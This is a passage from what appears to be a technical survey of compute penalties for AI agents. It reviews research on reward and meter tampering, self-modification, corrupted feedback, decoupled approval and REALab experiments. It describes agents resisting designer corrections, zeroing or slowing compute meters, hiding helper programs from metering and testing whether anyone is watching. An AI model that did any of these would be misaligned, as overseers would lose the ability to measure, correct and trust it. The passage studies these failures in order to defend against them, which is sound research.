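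The paper compares the agents on another version of the diamond-collecting board, where the initial rule wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects the rule. Two other tiles let the agent switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A change-aware agent avoids the user and both tiles, because any change would lead it to collect fewer rocks later. A change-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles, so the user corrects its rule along the way and it then collects diamonds.

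The same comparison applies to a penalty weight. In the earlier worked example at λ = 2, an honest agent stops at 16.1 units. Suppose the agent can reset λ to 0 before it starts, and the machine stops every task after 60 units, when the work is worth 99.8 points. Each agent expects the following scores.

| Plan | Ordinary agent | Change-aware agent | Change-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave λ at 2 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
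| Reset λ to 0, then work | 99.8 | −20.2 | 47.8 |

The ordinary agent resets λ because computation would then carry no penalty. The change-aware agent also predicts that it would use all 60 units after a reset, but it subtracts 2 points for each unit, so it leaves λ alone. The change-ignoring agent expects to stop at 16.1 units whether or not it resets λ. It is wrong, because if it resets λ, it will follow the new rule at the next step and use all 60 units.

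A change-ignoring agent therefore has no reason to reset λ or to be careful with it. It might delete the file that stores λ while freeing up disk space. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved more generally that an agent that ignores how a change to itself will affect its later behaviour is indifferent to such changes, and may damage itself by accident.

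The change-aware agent is careful, but it also resists correction. Suppose the designer set λ to 1 by mistake and plans to raise it to 2. At λ = 1, the agent expects to use 23.0 units and earn 67.0 points. After the correction it would stop at 16.1 units, which is worth only 63.9 points by its present rule, so it would gain 3.1 points by avoiding the correction. If the designer planned to raise λ to 5, it would gain 23.9 points. The agent has most reason to resist when the designer's mistake is largest. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues more broadly that an agent has an incentive to modify any human enforcement process that stands between it and its goal.

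A designer who expects to adjust λ by trial and error, as Graves had to with his own weight, probably needs a change-ignoring agent and should protect the stored value from accidents by other means. Change-ignoring agents also need less compute because they don't have to predict future reward rules. Everitt and colleagues give a procedure for the change-aware agent that works backwards from the last step and finds the best action for every combination of state and reward rule. If λ could take ten values, the agent would have ten times as many combinations to work through. When the meter counts planning, this extra work increases the change-aware agent's penalty.

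Even a change-aware agent protects λ only from changes it can foresee. The 2016 proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify the agent itself. If it doesn't know that a clean-up script will delete λ, it has no more reason to avoid running the script than an agent that is indifferent to losing λ.

### Which kind training produces

Some learning methods may produce one kind of agent without anyone intending it. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose chosen actions don't always take effect, for instance because a supervisor overrides them, and asked whether a trained agent would try to avoid being overridden.

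Whether an agent learns to avoid being overridden depends on how its training method evaluates behaviour. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action at every later step. The agent therefore learns to behave as if no one will ever override it, and has no incentive to hide from the supervisor. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the total reward they earn. If overrides reduce that reward, evolution strategies favour policies that avoid them.

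Sarsa, another common method, can learn to avoid overrides if it estimates value from the next action that actually takes effect. A version that instead uses the next action the agent's own policy would have chosen ignores overrides. Langlois and Everitt also point out that agents which ignore overrides don't learn to avoid damaging themselves, which matches the 2016 result.

These findings concern changes to an agent's actions, not to its reward rule. Everitt and colleagues take them only as a sign that Q-learning may tend to produce change-ignoring agents and some versions of Sarsa change-aware ones. This should be tested before anyone relies on it for a compute penalty, for example by giving agents trained with each method a λ they could reset and a supervisor who sometimes corrects it.

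### Three assumptions about the penalty rule

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that judges the future by its present objective has no reason to corrupt its reward rule, but their result requires the rule to be private, uninformative and state-based. A compute penalty can break each of these conditions.

A rule is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This is doubtful when the machine's host uses λ for other purposes. Suppose the host bills the agent's project λ dollars per unit of computation, and the agent can spend whatever is left on data. Lowering λ then leaves more money for data, which improves the agent's work. The agent gains from this even if it still scores its plans with the old λ. The same applies if the host slows the agent down according to a formula that contains λ.

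A designer can restore privacy by keeping two copies of λ, one for the agent's reward and one for the host. The agent then has no reason to touch the copy in its reward rule, but the host's copy is an ordinary part of the world, and the agent may still have reason to lower it. Training might help if the throttle works by replacing some of the agent's actions with "wait". An agent trained to ignore overrides should have no incentive to escape such a throttle, but it would plan badly because it would not account for the delays.

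An agent might also change its reward function to convince other agents that it will cooperate, as Everitt and colleagues mention. On a shared processor, an agent could raise its λ where the others can see it, so that they trust it not to take more than its share.

Privacy may fail even for an agent working alone on its own machine, because λ affects how long the agent thinks, and thinking time affects the machine. Privacy holds if the agent decides how long to think, since λ still acts through the agent's decisions. But if thinking time responds automatically to λ, then λ affects the machine without going through those decisions. The 2016 proof has a similar weakness. It assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it modifies itself, but an agent that rewrites its code to run twice as fast will see a different reading on its meter.

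The rule is uninformative if it doesn't help the agent predict what will happen next. A designer who raises λ when the data centre is busy breaks the assumption that the rule is uninformative, because the agent can then infer from λ how busy the data centre is. A change-aware agent might also lower λ as an experiment. If someone restores the value within a minute, the agent learns that somebody is watching. The change-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it would never look at later versions of the rule.

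A state-based rule scores each moment by the state of the world at the time, not by the version of the reward rule then in force. A charge of λ times the reading meets this condition if the state includes the reading. Adding a 100-point fine for any change to λ would violate it, because the reward would then depend on the rule itself. The agent would have a reason to keep λ fixed, even against the designer. Another reason to avoid such fines, given in the 2016 paper, is that some self-modifications are useful. An agent might rewrite its code to do the same work with less computation, and a rule that punished every rewrite would punish that too.

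### Why the reading is still exposed

Even if all three assumptions hold, the agent can have a reason to falsify its meter. The reward rule takes the reading as its input, and the agent scores the readings it predicts. In the worked example, an ordinary agent gains 19.2 points by slowing the clock to half speed at λ = 2. A current-objective agent gains just as much, because slowing the clock lowers the predicted readings without changing the rule.

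Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their 2016 paper. They describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its goal with one that is always fully satisfied. An agent that judges the future by its present goal won't use the bug, because it would then stop trying to win. But they warn in a footnote that the agent might still alter the chess program to report a high reward without a win.

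Current-objective scoring therefore protects λ and the formula that uses it, but not the number that goes into the formula. The timer exploits described earlier would still have received their full reward, because they didn't change the rule for turning a time into a score.

### Charging for what would have happened

Everitt and colleagues describe another way to keep an agent from gaining by influencing the reward rule. The agent uses the rule that would have been in force if it had followed a fixed safe policy. The designer picks a policy that should influence the rule as little as possible. On the board with rocks and diamonds, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the rule, so it collects diamonds.

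With λ wrongly set to 1, such an agent could predict the designer's correction to 2 and immediately stop at 16.1 units. It gains nothing by avoiding the correction and can plan for it in advance. It may still have an incentive to learn more about what the designer would have done, and the paper warns that the agent might use unpleasant means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. Predicting what would have happened under the safe policy takes extra computation, which an intact meter would count.

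This approach was designed for the reward rule. A designer could try it on the meter, but which part of the meter they apply it to matters a great deal.

Suppose the designer applies it to the reading, and the safe policy uses 10 units. The agent then loses 20 points whatever it does, so it gains nothing by slowing the clock or by computing less. It does best to use all 60 units, for work worth 99.8 points and a net reward of 79.8. The agent loses its reason to tamper only because its own computation no longer lowers its reward.

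The method works better on the meter state. The agent's charge becomes

λ × f(c, θ_safe)

where c is the agent's actual use and θ_safe is the meter state that would have resulted from the safe policy. If the safe policy leaves the clock alone, θ_safe is the original full-speed setting. An agent that slows the clock and computes for 23.0 units now loses 46.1 points instead of 23.0. Its net reward is 43.9, which is less than the 47.8 it would get by stopping at 16.1 units. It still pays for every unit it uses, and slowing the clock doesn't lower the charge.

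Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalize this method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. When scoring a plan, the agent assumes that the plan doesn't affect the delicate part but can affect everything else. Current-objective scoring does this by holding the reward rule at its present value. For a compute penalty, the meter state would be the delicate part, and true use could still vary with the plan.

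The value the designer holds fixed also matters. In one of their examples, an agent can take a long path to an ice cream for 1 point or a short one for 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent that scores its plans as if the person will stay put takes the long path. But if the person is already in the river, it takes the short one. A metered agent that scores its plans as if the clock will stay at its present speed would behave similarly. It wouldn't slow the clock on purpose, but if the clock were already running slow, it would take advantage of the lower charge. The designer can avoid this by having the agent score its plans as if the clock ran at its original speed.

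Removing the incentive doesn't stop side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated article recommender. The agent no longer had a reason to manipulate users' preferences, which changed more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The preferences still changed because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations had some effect. A meter could have the same problem if heavy computing heats a sensor and shifts its calibration. The agent's charge wouldn't reflect the shift, but anyone else who relied on the sensor would get a false reading.

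A more serious problem arises when the designer improves the meter in response to the agent's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues note that this kind of agent may ignore a real correction if no one would have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the agent starts sending work to helper programs, and the designer extends the meter to count them. Under the safe policy the agent would not have used helpers, so the designer would have had no reason to extend the meter. The agent therefore goes on scoring its plans with the old meter, which misses the helpers. To avoid this, the designer would have to make the meter count helpers from the start or be able to replace θ_safe directly.

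It is also hard to work out what the meter state would have been. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't generally establish such effects over more than one time step, so a designer needs a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect. This may be easier for a clock than for a person's preferences, since the designer can record the clock's original settings.

The charge depends on the agent's true compute use, which is harder to obtain. If the clock reads 11.5 and the designer knows that it runs at half speed, the agent used 23.0 units. But if the agent has stopped the clock at zero, the reading is the same after one unit as after sixty, and knowing the original calibration doesn't help. Then c has to come from another source, such as the agent's own estimate of how much it computed.

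## Penalising the computation an agent believes it used

An agent that has stopped its clock may still know roughly how long it has been computing. A belief-based penalty uses the agent's own estimate of its true use instead of the meter reading, so a false reading lowers the penalty only if the agent believes it.

The approach began as a reply to a thought experiment. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. At each step, the agent sends the box a program along with its ordinary action. The box runs the program on the observation from the environment, and the agent sees only the output. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

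Ring and Orseau argued, without full proofs, that three of four kinds of agent would use the box. A reinforcement learner would set its reward to the maximum at every step. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would feed itself the shortest series of observations that meets the goal. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations would make them trivial to predict. The fourth kind, an agent that seeks knowledge, would not use the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

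The reinforcement learner doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, let P be its confidence that there is a box and r the average reward it would earn without using one. Using the box earns at least P on average. Not using it earns at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

In the earlier worked example, an honest agent nets 47.8 points out of 100 at λ = 2 and 15.3 at λ = 5. If we use those scores as r, the heavier penalty lowers the confidence the agent needs from 66 per cent to 54 per cent.

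Ring and Orseau also point out that the reinforcement learner can still see the rest of the world because it replaces only its reward, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves. A metered agent is like the reinforcement learner because it needs to falsify only one number.

### Scoring the model instead of the observation

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replied that designers should compute an agent's utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from everything it has done and observed. The designer's formula then scores the states of that model, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are:

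utility = Σ P(state | history) × U(state)

Hibbard got the idea from his own motives. He cared about his dogs' happiness, and when he couldn't see them, he judged how happy they were from his mental model of them resting in the kitchen. Watching a film would change what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, an agent earns a point whenever its previous action matches a variable in its environment. The variable takes a new random value only every fourth step, so an agent that watches it averages 0.875 points per step. The agent can also set its own observations to anything, but it would then lose track of the variable and average only 0.5. Hibbard showed that the agent leaves its observations alone in both examples, but he didn't prove this for a broad class of agents.

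With a compute meter, the formula would score the agent's belief about c. At λ = 2, an agent that zeroes the counter and then computes for 60 units still knows it used 60, so it expects to end with −20.2 points. It does better to stop at 16.1 units and end with 47.8 points, whatever the counter shows. The penalty can also cover computation that the meter doesn't record. An agent that sends half its job to another machine knows it did so, and the designer can define use to include that half.

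Hibbard's agents have a stronger reason than a metered agent to keep their observations accurate, because they earn points for being right about the variable, while a metered agent earns nothing for being right about c. If a metered agent stops the clock and becomes unsure whether it used 20 units or 40, its expected charge is 30λ, the same as its average charge with a working clock. The penalty therefore gives it no reason to stop the clock or to keep it running. It may still want an accurate clock for planning, but it could stop the clock for an unrelated reason, or by accident, without expecting a higher charge.

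### Charging for the whole history

Everitt and colleagues compare Hibbard's proposal with a history-based reward function, which takes as input everything the agent has observed and done. They show that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based function that gives the agent no reason to falsify its observations. On the board with rocks and diamonds, such a function would reward the agent only if it steps up, steps right and then stops. The result has little practical use in this form, because a designer who could write that function could program the steps directly.

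A history-based penalty for computation seems more practical. If the history shows that the agent slowed the clock, the designer can correct the reading before applying the penalty. With a language model, the designer can count the words the model wrote while reasoning instead of using the counter.

But histories in these models record only observations and actions, not the thinking between them. A chess program that examines a million positions before it moves adds only the move to its history. Everitt and colleagues note that a belief can't contain more information than the history it summarises. If the history contains no information about how long the program thought, a belief computed from it won't either. The agent would need another source of information about its own workings.

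### Conditions on the belief

The agent therefore needs a model of itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* leaves the agent's physical implementation out of the framework, though Hibbard suggests that including it in an agent's model would be useful. Keeping such a model up to date takes computation, which the agent also has to count. This doesn't lead to an endless regress if the tracking takes only a small share of the total. If that share is 5 per cent, an agent that uses 16.1 units on its task uses 16.1 / 0.95, or 16.9 units in all.

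Errors are a bigger problem. An agent that underestimates its use by 20 per cent at λ = 2 behaves as if λ were 1.6, and it stops at 18.3 units instead of 16.1. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than tampering with its reward, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. The harm from such mistakes gives an agent a strong reason to correct them, but underestimating its own computation does it no comparable harm and lowers its penalty.

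The designer also has to translate the belief into a number. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one predictive model represents 90 per cent confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would reward opposite behaviour in the two cases. They warn that an agent could game a reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. For instance, if the designer fitted the translation on tasks that the agent did alone, the translation may treat the agent's belief state as idleness when the agent is waiting for a helper that it knows is computing.

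An agent might even gain by not knowing how much computation it used. Suppose the penalty is 2 points for every unit above 30, and the agent is equally likely to have used 20 units or 40. If it finds out which, it loses nothing half the time and 20 points the other half, or 10 on average. If it stops the clock and never finds out, its best estimate is 30 units, and a designer who applies the penalty to that estimate deducts nothing. Hibbard's formula avoids this by calculating the penalty for each possibility before averaging, so the expected penalty is 10 points whether or not the agent finds out.

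The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal its true compute use. Everitt and colleagues explain that a model trained to predict observations need not represent something that never affects them. On their board, the agent can remove the fake diamonds later and see the real ones, so keeping track of where the real ones are helps the model predict observations. If a compute counter stays at zero permanently and nothing else the agent sees depends on c, the model can predict every observation without tracking c. An occasional outside check, such as a monthly bill, would make tracking c useful for prediction. The agent would have to be unable to falsify the bill, but the designer wouldn't need to base the penalty on it.

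The last condition is that nobody alters the predictive model to lower the charge. Everitt and colleagues find that a change-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its model if the reward function stays fixed and the model is private. A change-aware agent may have reason to preserve the model. But a metered agent doesn't meet the privacy condition, because running its model uses power and time. It would save computation by switching to a smaller model, which might no longer track the agent's own use.

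Training can also corrupt the estimate without any decision by the agent. If training adjusts the whole network to raise reward, it can raise it by lowering the estimate. At λ = 2 and 16.1 units of use, an estimate 10 per cent too low raises the reward by 3.2 points without changing the work. Graves's networks learned a similar way around the penalty. To prevent this, a designer could train the part of the network that produces the estimate only on how well it predicts later evidence of use, and stop the reward from adjusting that part.

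### Use or display?

Even a careful learner may be unable to tell which quantity the designer wants to penalise. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. People might give it a large reward to show that they like something about the world, but the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and in the paper's words "no observation can refute that".

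An agent penalised for compute could believe that the penalty depends on the compute it uses or on the compute the meter displays. While the meter is intact, the two amounts are equal, so both hypotheses predict every penalty exactly. Completing more tasks therefore doesn't change the relative odds of the two hypotheses, and the agent favours whichever it initially thought more likely.

An agent that can't tell them apart has a reason to tamper. The table uses the earlier worked example at λ = 2 and ignores the cost of tampering.

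| Plan | Net reward if the penalty follows use | Net reward if the penalty follows the display |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the meter alone and stop at 16.1 units | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Zero the meter and stop at 16.1 units | 47.8 | 80 |
| Zero the meter and use 60 units | −20.2 | 99.8 |

Zeroing the meter and stopping at 16.1 units is never worse for the agent than leaving the meter alone, and it is 32.2 points better if the designer computes the penalty from the display. If zeroing the meter loses the agent 2 points, the agent should do it as soon as it thinks there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that the penalty is based on the display. If it is, the agent learns this when it sees its penalty, and can use all 60 units on the next task.

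The designer might notice and enter the correct charge by hand. The agent could then conclude that the penalty depends on the final charge on its record. This also fits all the data, and an agent that believed it would try to alter the record next.

A belief-based penalty moves this ambiguity from the agent to the designer. The agent no longer has to infer the rule from its penalties, because the designer defines the rule in terms of the agent's model, but the designer has to find the part of that model that represents true use. When the meter is intact, a part that represents the meter's display matches true use just as well. The designer can tell the two apart by running known amounts of work with a slowed clock, but only for the kinds of false reading the designer thinks to stage. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar limit for agents that learn an intended reward function. The intended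 reward never appears in the data, so the designer has to specify how the data relate to it.

### Assumptions and objections

Cohen and colleagues make their argument "given a few assumptions". Ambiguity leads to tampering only if the agent thinks of the display hypothesis, doesn't start with a strong bias towards the intended hypothesis, plans well enough to see that a test is worthwhile, and has actions that can affect the meter. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a blog post about the paper, acknowledges that one of the assumptions fails for an AI limited to a few simple actions, but says that internet access could make many complex ones available.

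The post also assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game if winning is possible. Here the game is between the agent and the people who protect its reward. Writing in The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion requires an agent that can defeat determined opponents. Resetting an unprotected counter takes far less ability, so the argument could apply to a compute meter well before it applies to human survival.

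Turner's objection that trained agents may not aim at reward applies here too. A network that has only learned a habit of stopping early doesn't represent either hypothesis about the penalty. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this objection and whether a comparison with evolution makes the problem less worrying. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet most people don't treat that as their goal. The experiments on o3 count somewhat against relying on agents not to aim at reward, since later snapshots increasingly followed the grader.

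The argument also assumes that the agent starts without a strong bias towards the intended goal, and a designer might try to build that bias in. De Font Reaulx proposes that an agent should read reward signals as information about an underlying value instead of as the value itself. An agent designed this way would not take a counter it had zeroed as evidence of low compute use. The designer would still have to make sure that the underlying value concerns actual compute use. Otherwise the agent might infer, from the same untampered data, that the value lies in low readings.

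Cohen and colleagues raise concerns about each of several existing remedies. Two of these remedies are easy to test with the numbers in the table. A myopic agent, which cares only about the near future, would still gain from zeroing the meter, because the benefit comes within the same task. A highly risk-averse agent ranks plans by their worst outcome. If zeroing the meter loses it 2 points, it would leave the meter alone, because zeroing would lower the worst outcome from 47.8 to 45.8. If zeroing lost it no points, it would be indifferent.

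### Costs that need no meter

Some environments penalise long thinking without anyone measuring it. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in games that carry on while the agent decides. The game advances one frame at a fixed interval, using whatever action the agent has submitted. An agent that thinks too long may find a good move for a situation that no longer exists. The objective contains only the game's rewards, with no reading m and no λ for a designer to choose.

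Their agent has a planner that simulates many possible continuations before it picks a move. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the planner runs 32 simulations per frame, and a small network called the gate chooses whether to plan for one, two, three or four frames. A fast "reflex" policy controls the game until the agent makes the planned move in the last frame. One pass through the gate takes far less computation than the search, so deciding how long to plan adds relatively little time. The researchers trained the planner first, froze it, and then trained the gate on the results of its choices.

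They also tested two board games, Speed Hex and Speed Go, in which the board doesn't change while the player thinks, but each simulation uses one tick of the player's clock. When the clock runs out, the reflex policy plays the remaining moves.

| Game | Best fixed thinking time | Thinking time chosen by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (score) | 2149 | 2370 |
| Tetris (score) | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake (score) | 14.91 | 16.54 |
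| Speed Hex (expected result) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (expected result) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gate learned to plan for longer when it had more time or when the choice mattered more. In Pac-Man, it reacted at once when a ghost was near and planned for four frames when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it planned longest on crowded boards. In the board games, it mostly chose the shortest search when it had 300 ticks left on the clock, and it chose deeper searches much more often when it had 4,100.

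The board games still use a meter, so an agent that could set back its clock could search for longer without penalty. Pac-Man has no such number to alter, and the ghosts keep moving even if the agent stops every clock on its machine. The agent would have to stop the game itself, which might be possible when the game is a program on a machine it can reach, but not when the environment is a road full of traffic. The agent might still falsify its score, so this setup protects only the penalty for thinking.

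However, the penalty depends on delay, not on computation. The planner in the three moving games runs an average of 32 simulations per frame whether the gate chooses one frame or four, so the gate changes when the agent computes but not how much. Faster hardware also reduces the penalty, since a chip twice as fast would finish a search of 128 simulations in two frames instead of four. When Muppidi and colleagues ran the game on one GPU and the planner on another, the fastest of three chip types stayed well within its time limits, while the slowest missed many deadlines at the highest frame rates. An agent that can rent a faster chip, or split its search across many machines, can therefore optimise harder for the same delay.

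The environment also determines how much an agent loses by delaying, regardless of how mild the designer wants the agent to be. An agent with a week to paint one car pink could search for most of the week and lose almost nothing. It may also be able to reduce the loss from delay by ordinary means, as a Pac-Man player does by staying away from the ghosts, or a contractor does by asking the customer for another week.

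## Learning from feedback the agent can falsify

Few tasks penalise slow thinking on their own, as Pac-Man does, so most designers will have to train an agent with a penalty based on measurements and reports of its compute use. If the agent can falsify the report, training may reward it for doing so. Some researchers accept that the agent can tamper with its feedback, and change how it learns so that tampering isn't rewarded.

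### The limit on any learner

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out the limits of any such method. In their model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. They judge an agent by its regret, meaning how much less true reward it gets than an agent that understood its environment from the start.

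Their impossibility result assumes that the true rewards could be anything and that the corruption could take any form. Under these assumptions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each environment with one whose true rewards are reversed, so a state with a true reward of 0.9 in one has a true reward of 0.1 in the other. Their corruption functions also differ, in a way that makes the observed rewards the same in both. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in each. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so a policy that does better in one does worse in the other.

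A compute meter can present the same puzzle. Suppose it reads 10 units for one search and 40 for another. The meter could be accurate, or it could be reporting 50 minus the true use. Unless the designer assumes something about how the meter can go wrong, the agent can't learn from any amount of data which search uses less compute.

Assuming that corruption is rare isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues considered an agent that treats observed rewards as evidence about the true rewards, which it tries to maximise. They constructed environments with at most two corrupt states where, for almost any initial beliefs, this agent can lose nearly all the reward available. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 points per step. The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't use observations from other states to check whether a high reward is corrupt.

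The problem is easier to solve if the agent can learn about one state while in another, which the paper calls decoupled feedback. If at most two states produce false reports, five reports from different states are enough to settle any question, because at least three will be true and therefore agree. One report from a state known to be safe is also enough. The proof assumes the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it may not apply to an agent that has permanently broken its only clock.

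### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to actions. Its agents learn from approval, a score that a supervisor gives an action after accounting for its long-term consequences. The agent can therefore choose the action with the highest score at each step without adding up later rewards. For a metered agent, the score would be the value the action adds to the task, minus λ times the computation it uses.

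Each step of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its policy, then independently draws a second action k from the same policy.
3. It takes action a and asks the supervisor about action k.
4. It receives a score for k, which the effects of a may have falsified.
5. Training adjusts the probability of k in state s according to that score. The score has no direct effect on the probability of a.

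In ordinary approval training, the action the agent takes is also the action that gets scored, so an agent that tampers with its score receives the inflated score as feedback on the tampering. Having a person score every proposed action before the agent takes it could prevent this, but the agent would have to wait for each score. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait.

To illustrate the difference, suppose an agent can either work normally or turn its counter back by 20 units, and currently does each half the time. An honest supervisor would give 10 points for working normally and 5 for turning back the counter. With λ at 1, turning back the counter adds 20 points to whatever score the agent receives at that step.

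| Action the agent asks about | Honest score | Average score when it asks about the action it takes | Average score when it asks independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Turn back the counter | 5 | 25 | 15 |

In the ordinary version, training gives turning back the counter a 15-point advantage over normal work. With independent questions, the agent receives the extra 20 points half the time, whichever action it asks about, so normal work keeps its 5-point lead.

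The general proof is short. Let δ(s, k) be the honest score and b the amount that tampering adds to it. The offset b may depend on the action taken, but not on the action the agent asks about. Let π(k | s) be the probability that the policy picks k, and let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in which a change to the network's parameters raises a quantity fastest. A policy-gradient update moves the parameters by an amount proportional to the score times ∇ log π(k | s). Its average is

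E[(δ(s, k) + b) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[b] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product because the agent drew a and k independently. Its second factor is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all actions k, whose probabilities always add up to 1. The offset therefore disappears, leaving the average update that honest feedback would give. If the agent asked about the action it took, b would depend on k and the term would not split. Individual updates still contain b, so tampering makes learning noisier, but it doesn't push the policy in any particular direction on average.

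### Which false readings the proof covers

The proof applies when tampering adds the same amount to every score. Suppose the supervisor's cost figures for three plans pass through a meter the agent can alter.

| Plan | True cost | Counter set back by 20 | Clock at half speed | Reading fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short search | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Medium search | 30 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Long search | 50 | 30 | 25 | 0 |

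Subtracting 20 from every cost preserves the ranking of the plans and the differences between their costs, so the guarantee holds. Setting every cost to zero erases the ranking. Uesato and colleagues exclude this kind of corruption because an agent can't learn anything from feedback that is always the same.

The proof doesn't cover the half-speed clock either, although that clock preserves the ranking. It halves the differences, which has the same effect as halving λ. Independent questions still help somewhat, because the false reading benefits whichever plan the agent asks about and doesn't specifically favor slowing the clock. But they can't restore the correct penalty on computation.

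A harder case is an action that improves only its own score. Suppose one action takes a helper program off the list of metered programs and then runs it. Once the agent has done this, the reported compute use of that action falls while that of every other action stays the same. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that decoupling may still work if the agent rarely picks these actions, but leave a rigorous treatment to later work.

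### Tampering in a simulated room

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a 3D simulation in which an agent steers a figure through rooms and collects apples. The agent learns only from the distance between two blocks, which the simulation positions to represent each reward or approval score. The agent can falsify the next score by moving one block, or all later scores by moving the other.

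Designers can also add meters, such as one that counts the apples collected. A meter stores its reading in other objects, which a feedback program uses to calculate the reward. The agent can't read these objects, but it can push them. Hiding a meter's reading therefore doesn't protect it from an agent that can reach the meter.

Uesato and colleagues trained agents on the Unlock Door task. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. In the table, "exposed" feedback passes through the blocks and "secure" feedback doesn't. Return is the true score.

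| Agent | Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Rewards, exposed | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | Rewards, exposed | 84% | 1.2 |
| Standard | Rewards, secure | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | Rewards, secure | 2% | 14.4 |
| Approval, Q-learning | Approval, exposed | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | Approval, exposed | 19% | 10.2 |
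| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | Approval, exposed | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | Approval, exposed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | Approval, exposed | 6% | 13.7 |
| Imitation of recorded behaviour | Demonstrations, secure | 8% | 14.0 |
| Imitation with the agent mostly in control (DAgger) | Demonstrations, secure | 8% | 14.0 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes, presumably by accident. The agent trained using decoupled approval with policy gradients disturbed them at the same rate and earned nearly as high a return.

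Much of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. Even without decoupling, the approval agents tampered in only 18 and 26 per cent of episodes. They collected apples until their route took them next to a block, then picked up the block. They had no reason to cross the room to reach one, because training reinforced each step based only on that step's score. This protection depends on the distance between the meter and the work, and an agent that writes and runs code may be able to reach a clock on the same machine with a single command.

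The approval agents also had better information than the standard agent because their scores came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, so the two aren't directly comparable. A fairer test of decoupling is to compare each approval agent with its decoupled version, which tampered 12 to 14 percentage points less. That difference is well above the variation between training runs, which was less than 3 points, though the researchers ran only two for most agents. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, they used an approval network trained to penalise tampering. The standard agent tampered in 68 per cent of episodes and the approval agents in 1 to 3 per cent, with or without decoupling.

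The "correction" in the table fixes a flaw in the Q-learning version. While an agent prefers to tamper, it often takes the tampering action and often asks about it. It therefore tends to receive inflated scores when it asks about tampering, even though it chooses each question independently of the action it takes. The correction makes larger updates for actions the agent seldom asks about. Uesato and colleagues ran a simple two-action test 100 times for each version. The agent favoured the intended action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs with the correction, in 15 without it, and in none when it asked about the action it took.

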